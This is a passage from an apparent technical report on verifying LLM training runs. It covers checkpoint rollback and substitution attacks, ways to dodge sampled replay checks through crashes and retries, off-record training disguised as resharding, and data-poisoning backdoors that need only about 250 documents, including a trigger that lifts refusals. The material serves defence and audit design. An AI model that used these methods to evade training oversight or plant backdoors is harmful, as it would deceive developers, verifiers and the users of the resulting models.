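The third step prevents what Burke and colleagues call a second-order rollback attack. Suppose the developer finds a backdoor in checkpoint 23,000 and withdraws the checkpoint. Later, a loss spike forces a rollback, and the operator asks storage for the list of approved checkpoints. An attacker returns last week's list, which has a genuine signature but still includes checkpoint 23,000. REBOUND would reject this list, because withdrawing a version adds a permanent marker to the history, and the old list does not match the latest digest.

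For the example run, a rollback record could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Index | 4 |
| Previous record | digest of record 3 |
| Abandoned state | digest of checkpoint 31,000 |
| Restored state | digest of checkpoint 23,000 |
| Reason | loss spike, with a digest of the loss log |
| Approval | signatures of the people who approved it |
| Data from here on | digest of the new list, with skipped batches marked |

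The next segment has index 5, and its input digest must match the restored state. The verifier also checks that the restored state is the output of an earlier record in the same chain. Record 3 stays in the chain, so its 8,000 steps still count towards the compute total. The attester should sign the rollback record before the job loads the checkpoint. Otherwise, an operator caught substituting a checkpoint could add a rollback record afterwards to explain it.

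Such a record shows that a rollback happened, but it doesn't prove why. An insider can provoke a loss spike, for instance by raising the learning rate, and then cite the real spike as evidence when requesting a rollback. Burke and colleagues accept that an authorised insider can misuse rollbacks, and they leave remedies, such as requiring approval from two of three people, to future work. The verifier can at least check whether the rollback was proportionate. PaLM's engineers went back about 100 steps, so going back 8,000 steps for one spike would need a good explanation.

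REBOUND adds little delay. In tests, it added less than a second to small software builds and about 10 seconds to a build that normally took 220 seconds. Rollbacks took less than a second longer than usual. With a history of about 100 releases, each operation took 0.5 to 1 second per object. If each of the 156 files in a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint were a separate object, recording a checkpoint would take about 1.3 to 2.6 minutes, but using a single manifest for all the files would avoid most of that time.

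### Counters that only go up

A rollback record is only useful if the attester knows after a crash which record was the latest. The attester cannot rely on storage to tell, because an attacker can restore the entire disk to an earlier state, including anything the attester wrote there. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROLLBACCINE* that a running program can detect stale data by comparing it with digests in memory. A crash erases those digests, so the program cannot distinguish a rolled-back disk from one that lost its latest writes in the crash.

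One solution is a monotonic counter, a hardware-protected number that software can raise but never lower. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Whenever a program saves its state, it raises the counter and includes the new value in the protected state. When it restarts, it compares the value in the loaded state with the counter. If the example run raises the counter once per checkpoint, the counter is at 31 after the third crash. The state saved with checkpoint 23,000 contains the value 23, so the attester rejects it.

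A crash can cause a false alarm in this procedure. Suppose the attester raises the counter to 32 and the machine crashes before saving checkpoint 32,000. The newest state in storage contains 31 while the counter is at 32, so an honest operator appears to have restored an old state.

If the attester instead saves first and raises the counter afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves a state labelled 32 while the counter is still at 31. If the attester accepts states that are one ahead, an attacker can crash it several times, collect several states labelled 32 and pick one. Burke and colleagues adopt a remedy from an earlier system, Ariadne, and raise the counter by two after every crash. In the example, the counter goes from 31 to 33, so none of the states labelled 32 can become valid. The attester then has to sign the recovered state again with the current value.

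Some other schemes repeat the interrupted operation after a crash. According to Brandenburger and colleagues, this works only if the operation always gives the same result. Repeating a training step on GPUs often gives a different result, unless the developer forces deterministic algorithms.

Brandenburger and colleagues also object that raising a counter can take several milliseconds. That delay matters for a server handling thousands of requests per second, but not for the example run, which saves a checkpoint only every 5.6 hours. Their other objection, that a counter belongs to a single machine, is more serious for training, because operators often replace a machine after a hardware failure and lose its counter. Some newer trusted execution environments, including Intel TDX and AMD SEV, have no built-in counter. Burke and colleagues suggest using a separate security chip, a hardware security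 module or a counter service over the network.

For training, a counter kept by a network service seems the best choice, because it survives the loss of any training machine. The first segment record should name the run's counter. Otherwise, an operator could set up a new one and raise it to the value that matches the stale checkpoint.

### Memory shared among clients

Brandenburger and colleagues propose having a service's clients keep track of its history instead of relying on a hardware counter. Their protocol, Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), protects a program in a trusted execution environment on a server that may be malicious. In a training run, the program would be the attester, and the clients could be a customer, an auditor and a regulator who regularly request the newest record.

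Each client stores a sequence number and a hash from its last reply. A request works as follows:

1. The client sends the request along with its stored number and hash.
2. The attester compares them with its own entry for this client and stops if they differ.
3. The attester processes the request, raises the sequence number to $t$ and computes a new hash $h' = H(h \,\|\, o \,\|\, t \,\|\, i)$, where $h$ is the previous hash, $o$ is the request and $i$ is the client.
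4. The attester saves its state and replies with the result, the new number and the new hash. It also includes the number of the latest request that a majority of clients are known to have observed.

Suppose the regulator has made one request per checkpoint and nobody else has made any. The last reply was numbered 31. The operator then restores the attester's state from checkpoint 23,000. The regulator's next request includes the number 31, but the attester finds 23 in its own table and stops. If the regulator never makes another request, nobody notices the rollback.

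The operator could also run two copies of the attester, one for the regulator and one for the customer and the auditor. Each copy would produce a consistent history. LCM cannot prevent this, but it ensures that the operator can never reunite the two groups without detection, because their hashes no longer match. The regulator would also notice that no majority ever confirms its new requests. The customer and the auditor would not get this warning, because they are a majority of the three clients. All three should therefore compare their latest hashes directly from time to time.

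LCM handles accidental crashes better than a simple counter does. If a client receives no reply, it resends the request and marks it as a retry. An attester that crashed before saving its state processes the request normally. If it crashed after saving, the client's number is out of date, but since the request is marked as a retry, the attester sends the stored reply instead of reporting an attack.

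In tests with a database inside a trusted execution environment, LCM reduced throughput to between 72% and 98% of its level without LCM. This overhead would hardly matter at one record every few hours. The trust assumptions are more of a problem. LCM requires the clients to be honest and trust each other, because they all share a secret key. It can transfer an attester to another machine without a trusted third party, but only if the old machine still works. If the hardware has failed permanently, as it has in many training breaks, a trusted administrator has to step in.

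### Replicated storage

Counters and client memory detect a stale state but cannot restore the current one. If an outsider has deleted checkpoint 31,000, the run still has to resume from an earlier one. Chu and colleagues call this limited protection "rollback detection". Their system, Rollbaccine, aims for "rollback resistance", meaning the program can continue as if the attack had not happened.

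Rollbaccine sits between the file system and the disk, so applications need no changes. It encrypts, hashes and numbers every write on the main machine and sends it to one or more backup machines. If an application requires a write to be permanent before continuing, Rollbaccine waits until the backups confirm that they have received that write and all earlier ones. It copies other writes in the background, since an ordinary disk may also lose those in a crash.

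After a crash, the restarted machine contacts the others and finds the one with the most recent writes. It copies that machine's hashes, scans its own disk and replaces every block that does not match. It also receives a new identity, because an attacker might have faked the crash and kept the old machine running. A separate fault-tolerant service tracks which machines are in the group.

On a database, a distributed file system and a web server, Rollbaccine reduced throughput or increased latency by at most 19%. Throughput fell by 71% in a mail-server test that constantly forced writes to disk. In tests of individual disk operations, background writes had up to 45% overhead, and the latency of forced writes rose by up to 433%. Saving checkpoints involves a lot of data and few forced writes, so it is closer to the cases with lower overhead. The 95 GB of weights and optimizer state for a 7-billion-parameter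 model would take at least 76 seconds to send over the 10-gigabit network used in these tests, while checkpoints are 5.6 hours apart.

Chu and colleagues also simulated an attack by overwriting part of a 600 GB disk. Checking and repairing the disk took about 395 seconds. Restarting the machine took between 1 and 11 minutes, depending on whether the cloud provider moved it to new hardware.

An attacker who controls all the machines can still stop the recovery, but cannot make the program accept old data. The application also has to force its important writes to disk. If the attester signs a record before forcing it to disk, a well-timed crash can erase the record without any rollback.

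Rollbaccine protects the run against an outsider who deletes or restores files. The insider can still tell the job to load checkpoint 23,000 without changing the disk, and Rollbaccine does not stop this because reading an old file is a normal disk operation. Only the state link, or an attester that starts only from the latest checkpoint, can catch it.

### Repeating an update until it escapes a check

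Chu and colleagues illustrate the danger of rollbacks with a program that counts wrong passwords on disk and blocks the account after ten. An attacker who can crash the program and restore the disk to an earlier state gets unlimited guesses. The same attack works against a verifier who checks only a random sample of training updates.

The attester designed by Liu and Sharma repeats 1% of updates and compares the results. Suppose an attacker wants to train on undeclared data in 500 updates, and a check catches each bad update with probability 0.01. All 500 escape with probability

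$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

so the attacker would need about 152 complete attempts on average. Now suppose the attacker can restore the state before each update without anyone noticing, including the attester's own state. When a check catches a bad update, they go back, change the batch slightly to get a new random draw, and try again. Each bad update takes $1/0.99$ attempts on average, and all 500 take

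$$\frac{500}{0.99} \approx 505$$

A protection that seemed to require 152 training runs now costs five extra updates.

Even an attacker who can only go back to saved checkpoints needs little extra training. They can spread the 500 bad updates over 25 of the run's 1,000-step intervals, with 20 in each. All 20 updates in an interval go unchecked with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, so the attacker needs about 31 attempts to complete 25 intervals. The failed attempts add at most about 5,600 steps, or 14% of the run.

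Liu and Sharma rule out retries from an older checkpoint. The verifier registers one attempt for each nonce, the random number that identifies a run, and rejects the run if the trainer aborts it. The software also stops all training when a single update crashes. The trainer can still restart from the beginning with a new nonce, but Liu and Sharma consider this impractical. At a check rate of 1%, they estimate that an attacker would need $1/0.01 = 100$ full training runs to get one that passes.

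That estimate is wrong, because $1/0.01$ is the average number of updates between two checks. The number of runs depends on how many updates are bad:

| Bad updates | Chance that all escape | Average number of full attempts | Average number of bad updates tried, with unseen rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 101 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 20 | 303 |
| 458 | 1.0% | 100 | 463 |
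| 500 | 0.66% | 152 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 1,010 |

The estimate of 100 runs is right only for about 458 bad updates. Liu and Sharma's theorem also depends on the number of bad updates, $k$. Under the theorem, the chance of passing is at most a fixed probability raised to the power $k$. This limit is close to 1 for attacks with few bad updates.

The attacker also does not have to finish a failed attempt. They know when a check is happening, because the replay runs on their machine, and they can start over as soon as it catches them. If they place all 500 bad updates at the very beginning of the run, they need on average

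$$\frac{0.99^{-500} - 1}{0.01} \approx 15{,}100$$

updates to get 500 in a row past the checks. The remaining 39,500 steps bring the total to about 54,600, only 37% more than one honest run. Later training might weaken the effect of such early updates, so this attack may not suit every purpose. But the cost of training does not reliably deter retries. The verifier also has to count how many runs a developer has registered and abandoned, and treat a long series of aborted runs as a warning.

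### What it costs to reject aborted runs

Rejecting every aborted run is affordable only for short ones. At 20 seconds per step, the example run takes 222 hours. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, with an average of $\mu$ hours between them, the expected time to complete a run of $T$ hours without a crash is

$$\mu\left(e^{T/\mu} - 1\right)$$

On Lablup's cluster, with one crash every 56.2 hours, this comes to about 2,870 hours, or 120 days instead of nine. At the Llama 3 rate of one stop every 2.8 hours, the chance of an uninterrupted run is less than one in $10^{34}$. A ten-hour run on Lablup's cluster would finish on the first attempt about 84% of the time. The rule may therefore suit the academic experiments that Liu and Sharma mainly have in mind, but not a large pre-training run. It would also reject runs that stopped because of a code change, a loss spike or a scheduler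 reassigning the machines.

A more practical rule would accept crashes but reject any run with a failed check. The machine would then have to send out each result immediately, because if it waited for the next checkpoint, an attacker could crash the job after a failed check and the result would disappear with the lost steps. Liu and Sharma's software already sends its records to the verifier's server during training, and the server can save its progress if the connection drops. The attester would still need a way to continue its chain from a reloaded checkpoint.

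Even then, the attacker learns that a replay is coming before it produces a result, and can crash the machine in between. Checks would catch only about five of the 505 bad updates, so about five well-timed crashes are enough to avoid detection. These might not stand out, since the example run would stop about 80 times anyway at the Llama 3 rate.

The verifier can close this gap if training is deterministic. After each crash, the job must repeat the lost steps on the same batches, and the results must match the commitments the attester sent before the crash. The attester also replays the interrupted update. An attacker who repeats the bad update fails this replay, and one who replaces it with an honest update produces a commitment that does not match the earlier one. If training is not deterministic, an honest job's commitments may not match either, so the verifier cannot tell an honest job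 from an attack.

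## Resuming from another run's checkpoint

After the crash at step 23,700, the example run should reload checkpoint 23,000. Suppose the insider has meanwhile trained a second model of the same architecture on pirated books, and gives the job that model's checkpoint instead. This is a foreign checkpoint, meaning one produced by another run. Its arrays have the shapes the job expects, so it loads without an error. Segments 3 and 4 then train it on the declared data up to step 40,000. The released model has learned from pirated books for 23,000 steps and from the declared data for 17,000.

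The attester also signs the checkpoints of other runs on the same cluster, so an outsider could replace checkpoint 23,000 with one of them without forging a signature. The outsider would be limited to models that had been trained on the cluster.

The state link exposes the switch, just as it exposes an altered checkpoint, because the digest at the start of record 3 differs from the one at the end of record 2. The other six checks pass. The attester can also compare the two digests before the segment's first step and refuse to continue. If an outsider made the switch, this saves the developer 17,000 steps of useless training.

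### Where the input digest comes from

The state link works only if the attester hashes the bytes that the job actually loads. Some shortcuts produce a digest that looks right whatever the job loads:

| How the attester gets the input digest | Digest in record 3 | State link |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes the bytes as they enter memory | foreign checkpoint | fails |
| Hashes the files, then lets the job load them | whatever the files contained when hashed | fails, unless the attacker swaps the files after the hashing |
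| Copies it from the manifest stored beside the files | checkpoint 23,000, if the attacker leaves the old manifest in place | holds |
| Looks up the digest it once recorded for the file name | checkpoint 23,000, if the attacker keeps the name | holds |

In the last two cases, an honest attester signs a false record because it signs a digest it has not measured. Later records do not correct the mistake. The attester correctly hashes checkpoint 31,000 when the job saves it, record 4 correctly links to it, and all seven checks succeed.

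Hashing a checkpoint takes little time compared with a restart. At 2 GB per second, the 95 GB of weights and optimizer state for a 7-billion-parameter model take about 48 seconds to hash, while loading took a median of 31 minutes on Lablup's cluster. Resharding makes hashing harder. When a job resumes on a different number of GPUs, each machine may read only parts of many files, so no process reads a whole file to hash. The manifest should then list digests of small blocks, which each machine can check as it reads them.

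### Replacing only part of the checkpoint

An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and replace the rest of the checkpoint. This works if the attester hashes only the weight files, perhaps because the verifier will later compare those files with the released model.

Adam's running averages are the most dangerous part to leave uncovered. At step 23,000, each update lowers a weight by about $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ and $v$ are the averages of the gradient and its square. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the influence of the loaded $m$ shrinks by a tenth at every step, so its total effect on the weight is

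$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}\,(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots) = -9\,\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

as long as $v$ stays roughly constant. Take $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\sqrt{v} = 0.01$. An average from another genuine run, say $m = 0.005$, moves the weight by about 0.001, which later training probably erases. But a forged value of $m = 0.185$ moves it by 0.05, and many weights in a language model are no larger than that. An attacker who calculates a suitable $m$ for every weight can push the model close to a target of their choice within a few dozen steps, without touching a weight file.

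A verifier with access to the optimizer state could catch the crudest forgeries. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, honest training cannot make $m$ larger than about $7.3\sqrt{v}$, but the forged value is $18.5\sqrt{v}$. A forger who stays within the limit can still move every weight by about 0.02, so this check cannot replace a digest.

A foreign data position changes which examples the model sees. If the job loads a position of 25,000 with checkpoint 23,000, it skips 2,000 batches and trains segment 3 on batches 25,001 to 33,000, while the verifier would infer batches 23,001 to 31,000 from the step range. The attester should therefore record the position that the job starts from, and the verifier should compare it with the step range. A digest of the position file is not always an adequate substitute. The Meta system described earlier updates this file at every step but saves the full state less often,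 so after the crash the file would contain 23,700 and an honest job would have to set it back to 23,000.

The random-number state controls dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. In some jobs it also determines the order of the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) lists reordering attacks, in which a trainer steers the weights by rearranging genuine examples. An insider who can load any random state can try many in advance and pick one that gives a useful order.

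The records therefore need to cover all of these parts:

| Part of the state | What a foreign copy changes | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | everything the model has learned | digest of every weight file |
| Adam's running averages | direction and size of the next updates | digest of every optimizer file |
| Step number and learning-rate schedule | size of the updates | values that match the step range and configuration |
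| Data position | which batches the job reads | the position itself |
| Random-number state | dropout, sometimes the data order | digest of the state for every process |

Separate digests for the parts are more useful than one digest of everything. Engineers sometimes skip batches on purpose after a loss spike, as Google did with PaLM. With separate digests, the verifier can see that only the data position changed and look for a record that authorises the skip.

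Liu and Sharma's attester hashes the weights and the optimizer state separately. They count the learning-rate schedule as part of the optimizer state, and cover random seeds either there or with the data batch. If a trainer swaps the optimizer state between two updates, the hashes no longer match. If the trainer produces a false state during an update, both hashes in the link are computed from that false state and still match, so only a replay can reveal it. Their checkpoint hash includes the optimizer state only through the optimizer-state hash, which nobody can recompute from a reloaded file once the attester has discarded the secret coefficients. A version of their method that reloads checkpoints after a crash would therefore also need a full digest of the optimizer state.

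### The unverified start of the chain

Segment 1 has no earlier segment, so the verifier can compare its input digest only with the developer's own declaration. The verifier cannot tell from a digest whether the weights are random numbers or a finished model. A developer can therefore train a model on pirated books for 200,000 steps, declare the result as the initial weights of the example run, and have the attester record the next 40,000 steps. Every record is true and all seven checks succeed, but the records cover only a sixth of the training that produced the model. In the extreme case, which Choi and colleagues mention, the developer declares the finished model as its own initial weights.

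A verifier who receives the initial weights can check whether they look random. An untrained language model spreads its predictions roughly evenly over its vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,288 tokens its average loss is about $\ln 100{,}288 \approx 11.5$. A trained model's loss is much lower. But the developer can replace the last layer with random numbers, which raises the loss and leaves the rest of the trained network intact. According to Choi and colleagues, statistical checks of whether an initialization looks random are loose enough for an attacker to exploit.

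The optimizer state also needs checking. Adam's running averages should be zero before the first step. If the first input digest covers only the weights, a developer can start from properly random weights with a forged optimizer state and use that state to push the weights towards those of a hidden model.

Liu and Sharma accept some risk at the start of training because they want their method to support fine-tuning. Their verifier has the full initial weights and optimizer state. They make no claim about what this state contains, but they assume that the trainer cannot use it to smuggle in unlimited undeclared information without the verifier noticing on inspection. This is a strong assumption, because their largest model takes up about 4 GB at two bytes per weight, and nobody can tell from billions of numbers what data a model has learned from. They limit the size of the update function,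 but the initial state can hold far more hidden data.

### Recomputing the initial weights

If a run is supposed to start from random weights, the verifier can generate them again. Choi and colleagues propose a way to do this that also ties the weights to the training data. The developer computes a seed $s$ from the examples $d_1, \dots, d_a$:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

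Here $H$ is a hash function, $\circ$ joins values, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, which lets them run several experiments on the same data. One public random-number generator turns $s$ into the initial weights, and another turns $s$ into the order of the data.

In the example run, the developer would give the verifier the hashes of the examples and $s_{\text{rand}}$. The verifier computes the seed, generates the weights, adds zeros for Adam's averages and the prescribed starting values for the rest of the state, and compares the digest of the result with the input digest in record 1. A pretrained model fails this comparison unless the developer can find a seed that generates it. $s_{\text{rand}}$ allows about 4.3 billion attempts per dataset, which is far too few for a model with billions of weights. The generator must produce identical bits on both machines,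 including any rounding, or an honest run will also fail.

A seed supplied by the verifier would also rule out a pretrained start. But if the developer learned the initial weights before fixing the data, they could design examples that push those weights in a chosen direction. If the seed is derived from the dataset instead, changing even one bit of one example produces new initial weights and a new data order, so the examples no longer match the weights they were designed for. Choi and colleagues argue that such attacks are probably infeasible, but they do not prove it. They also leave open whether some examples could push almost any model in the same direction, though nobody yet knows how to make them.

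The developer must fix the dataset before the first step, which many large projects do not do. The proposal allows data to arrive in large portions, with a new seed to order each one. Each portion must be big enough that the developer cannot try different versions of it until the order suits them. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model's behaviour produces the data during training.

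### Warm starts with their own history

When a run deliberately starts from a trained model (a warm start), the verifier cannot recompute its starting weights from a seed alone and needs the earlier model's history. Record 1 can contain the digest of the last record in that model's chain, and Record 1's input digest must match the model at the end of that chain. The verifier then checks that chain in the same way, and any chain before it, until they reach initial weights that they can recompute. They must also add up the compute totals of all these runs.

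A chain of attestations works best inside one company. If another developer trained the base model, the verifier must also trust that developer's attester. Older models have no chain, and nobody can create one for them now. Even simple declarations of a model's base are unreliable. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and that the field naming a model's base is optional, unverified and often empty. Its example is Reflection-70B, which its makers promoted in 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune until other developers compared its weights and found that they did not support the claims.

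If the base model has no attested history, the chain should record that. The chain can still prove what the developer did to the model afterwards, but it can't prove that the model was never trained on stolen data, which a customer may need to know.

### What a run-level statement detects

A run-level statement signed after training detects neither attack. It doesn't record the foreign checkpoint loaded at step 23,000. Recomputing the initial weights from a seed doesn't help much either. The verifier can confirm that the file the release engineer hashed contains the right random numbers, but the engineer never saw whether the job loaded it.

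A continuous observer catches the switch at step 23,000, provided it hashes the whole state the job loads. At the start of the run, the observer has no earlier checkpoint to compare with, so it will sign for a run that starts from a pretrained model. The verifier therefore needs the seed or the base model's history, as with a chain. The seed check is much more useful with an observer than with the release engineer, because the observer's digest describes the state the job actually loaded.

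### Testing whether two models are related

A verifier who doubts the digests can check the models themselves for signs that a checkpoint came from another run. One sign is a sudden jump in the weights, which Choi and colleagues found when they joined two training runs. The verifier can also test for traces of a shared origin.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from independent random weights. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so the test finds the closest counterpart in one model for each unit in the other and checks whether their positions match. If both models come from the same initial weights, unit 17 usually matches unit 17; otherwise the pairing is random. The test measures how closely the pairing follows the original order and combines the results from all layers into a p-value,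 the probability that independent models would match at least this closely.

They applied the tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models that share Llama-7B's architecture, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2-70B. A verifier could use the tests to catch a developer who secretly starts from a public model, but would need a copy of that model for comparison. The tests therefore couldn't detect a run that started from the pirated-books model, which nobody outside the company has seen.

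To detect the switch at step 23,000, the verifier could compare the checkpoints from steps 10,000 and 31,000. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset but with different initial weights and data orders. They compared the models at four points between 100 million and 18 billion training tokens, and the p-values were spread widely, as expected for independent models. A checkpoint from another run with its own random initialization should look just as unrelated, while two checkpoints from the same run should give a p-value close to zero.

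An insider can avoid this by starting the secret run from the same initial weights, or from checkpoint 10,000. Zhu and colleagues treat only the initial weights as random, and their tests cannot distinguish a direct descendant from a model that merely shares an ancestor. The basic test is also easy to defeat. The insider can find the closest match for each unit and rearrange the foreign model's units in that order. The model works exactly as before, but unit 17 now matches unit 17. A more robust version of the test pairs the units in each layer twice, using a different set of values each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Rearranging the units should not make unrelated pairings agree. The robust version has no proven p-values, but it behaved as expected on the 141 pairs of unrelated models and still detected related models after the researchers retrained individual layers from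 scratch.

Newer methods address parts of the problem. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats finding related models and working out which descends from which as separate tasks. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) addresses the first task by comparing weights, without any training data. Its method correctly classified ten public LLaMA-2 checkpoints, three as related and seven as unrelated, but its score is symmetric, so it doesn't show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) attempts the second task using only the probabilities that models assign to given answers. It assumes that a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's improvement on the parent's training data.

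The order of the training data offers a more direct test. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that language models remember recent examples better than older ones. They test whether the probability a model assigns to each training example correlates with the example's place in the training order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model should show no correlation. The correlation in a derived model is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many examples. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases.

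In the example run, the verifier could apply this test to the final model, first with the data from steps 1 to 23,000 and then with the rest. If the checkpoint was switched at step 23,000, only the later data should show a correlation. The test would work even if the secret run started from the same initial weights, as long as it used different data or a different order. If the secret run branched off at checkpoint 10,000, only the data from steps 10,001 to 23,000 should show no correlation. Later training weakens the traces but does not quickly erase them. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of the first pass through the data after OLMo had trained on another 544 billion tokens, and in a later OLMo version after 2.3 trillion.

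The same test exposed what appears to be an honest mistake. The widely used model pythia-2.8b-deduped is documented as trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but the test linked it to the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. The researchers had both orders to compare, whereas a verifier looking for undisclosed data has only the declared order and must draw conclusions from a missing correlation.

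That is a weaker basis for an accusation. A false accusation here would come from calling two related checkpoints unrelated, and the p-values limit only the risk of calling unrelated models related. The verifier should first confirm that the test finds a clear relationship where one certainly exists, for example between two checkpoints from the same segment.

The insider can also train the secret run on the declared data in the declared order, with the pirated books mixed in. The final model then shows the expected correlation throughout. Evidence that a model learned from the declared data does not rule out that it also learned from other data, an objection Liu and Sharma make to statistical tests in general.

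## Training outside the record and resuming from the result

An insider can train the model on hidden data without starting a second run. After the crash at step 23,700, they can copy checkpoint 23,000 to machines without an attester, train the copy for 500 steps on pirated books, and put the result back under the old name. They reset the step number to 23,000 and restore the old data position, so segment 3 reads the batches the verifier expects. The job loads the checkpoint without error and continues to step 40,000.

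The state link detects off-record training the same way it detects any other altered checkpoint. A single hidden step would break the link as surely as 500 would.

A run-level statement signed after training does not reveal the attack or any other change made during a break. Statistical tests help less than they do against a foreign checkpoint. The retrained checkpoint descends from the original, so a test for shared origin correctly shows that they are related. The model was trained on all the declared data in the declared order, so a test for traces of that order finds nothing missing. 500 hidden steps move the weights roughly as far as 500 ordinary steps would, so a comparison of neighbouring checkpoints may not show a jump.

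### How few documents a backdoor needs

Even very brief hidden training can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated each configuration with three random seeds.

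Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's output became when they added the trigger to a prompt. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

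Another set of experiments closely resembles the attack on the example run. The researchers loaded a checkpoint from halfway through the training of Pythia 6.9B, a public model with saved optimizer states, and continued training for a few hundred steps with poisoned documents mixed in. These documents taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned documents again mattered much more than their share of the data. But when the researchers packed many of them into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the switch. They suspect the model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data, in which case putting all 250 documents into one batch would not work.

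Souly and colleagues then trained some of these models on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. In the example run, 17,000 steps follow the break at step 23,000 and 9,000 follow the one at step 31,000. A backdoor from either break might therefore fade before release, but an insider would do better to attack late because fewer steps of training would follow. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive safety training, and more complicated behaviours may need more documents.

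### Disguising the training as a conversion or repair

The state link compares digests, so the insider can use a legitimate reason for the digest to change, such as resharding, as cover for extra training. Suppose the example run resumes on fewer GPUs after the second crash, and the insider trains checkpoint 23,000 for 500 steps during the conversion. An engineer signs a note that the conversion turned the checkpoint into a file with a new digest. Record 3 starts from that digest, so the sequence looks complete.

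The verifier should repeat the conversion. Resharding only rearranges numbers, so running the same program on the original checkpoint should produce exactly the same bytes. This takes little compute compared with repeating any training. The attester should also record the conversion as a separate entry, with an input digest, an output digest, the digest of the program and a step count of zero. The verifier needs to make sure that the approved program does not accept a patch file with new weights, because otherwise an accurate record could still conceal the attack.

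The developer can avoid most of these entries by hashing the checkpoint's contents instead of its files. The attester would hash the values of the named arrays in a fixed order, however many files hold them, so resharding would not change the digest.

Changing the number format is harder to verify because it involves rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart. The insider can't choose how to round if the verifier requires the nearest BF16 value for every weight. But if the verifier accepts either neighbour, the insider can shift each weight of that size by up to 0.00024, almost as much as one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.0003. Shifts like this across billions of weights might be enough to change the model's behaviour.

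Repairs need an even stricter rule. If storage damages one of the checkpoint's files and the developer restores it from a backup, the digest matches the original again, so no exception is needed. Any other repair puts new numbers into the checkpoint. The record can list the damaged blocks, and the verifier can confirm that everything else stayed the same, but an insider can falsely claim that any block was damaged. It is safer to refuse such repairs and go back to checkpoint 22,000 with a rollback record, although this loses 1,000 steps of training.

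### Training on undeclared data inside a segment

The insider can also make the training job read the hidden data, instead of using the break between segments. Segment 3 starts from the correct checkpoint, trains on the declared data plus some poisoned documents, and saves checkpoint 31,000. The attester correctly hashes both checkpoints, and every state link holds.

Whether the record is still true depends on how the attester obtains the data digest. If it hashes a list of files before the segment starts, the digest shows which files the developer has, but not which ones the job reads. To check what the job reads, the attester needs to hash each batch on its way to the GPUs and compare it with the list. Liu and Sharma's attester also replays a random sample of updates. A verifier can also repeat part of the segment, or test whether suspected extra data would explain the result.

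Running extra steps leaves more evidence than replacing data does. If the job computes 8,500 steps and reports 8,000, the segment takes 2.8 hours longer than it should, and an attester that counts updates will detect the difference. Replacing some of the declared documents takes no extra time. At 1,000 documents per step, segment 3 contains 8 million documents, so 250 poisoned ones are about 0.003% of the total.

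### Training after the last record

The attester signs its final record at step 40,000, but the developer may not release the model until weeks later. In that time, an insider can add a backdoor by training the model further, and no clean training will follow to weaken it. The check on both ends of the chain detects this because the released weights no longer match the last record.

The comparison is harder if the developer fine-tunes the model before release, because fine-tuning legitimately changes the digest. Fine-tuning is also a good opportunity for an attack. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests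 as a model fine-tuned on clean data. A customer who only tests the model's behaviour would probably miss the backdoor, so the chain of records has to continue through fine-tuning until release.

Many developers never release a model file and only answer requests over the internet, so a verifier cannot hash the model that customers use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss the related problem of how one country can be sure that it is evaluating another's real model. They suggest using trusted execution environments to confirm that the weights under evaluation are the same as those in training or deployment. For a chain of segment records, this means that the machines answering requests must attest which weights they load. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

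### Training a copy that never returns

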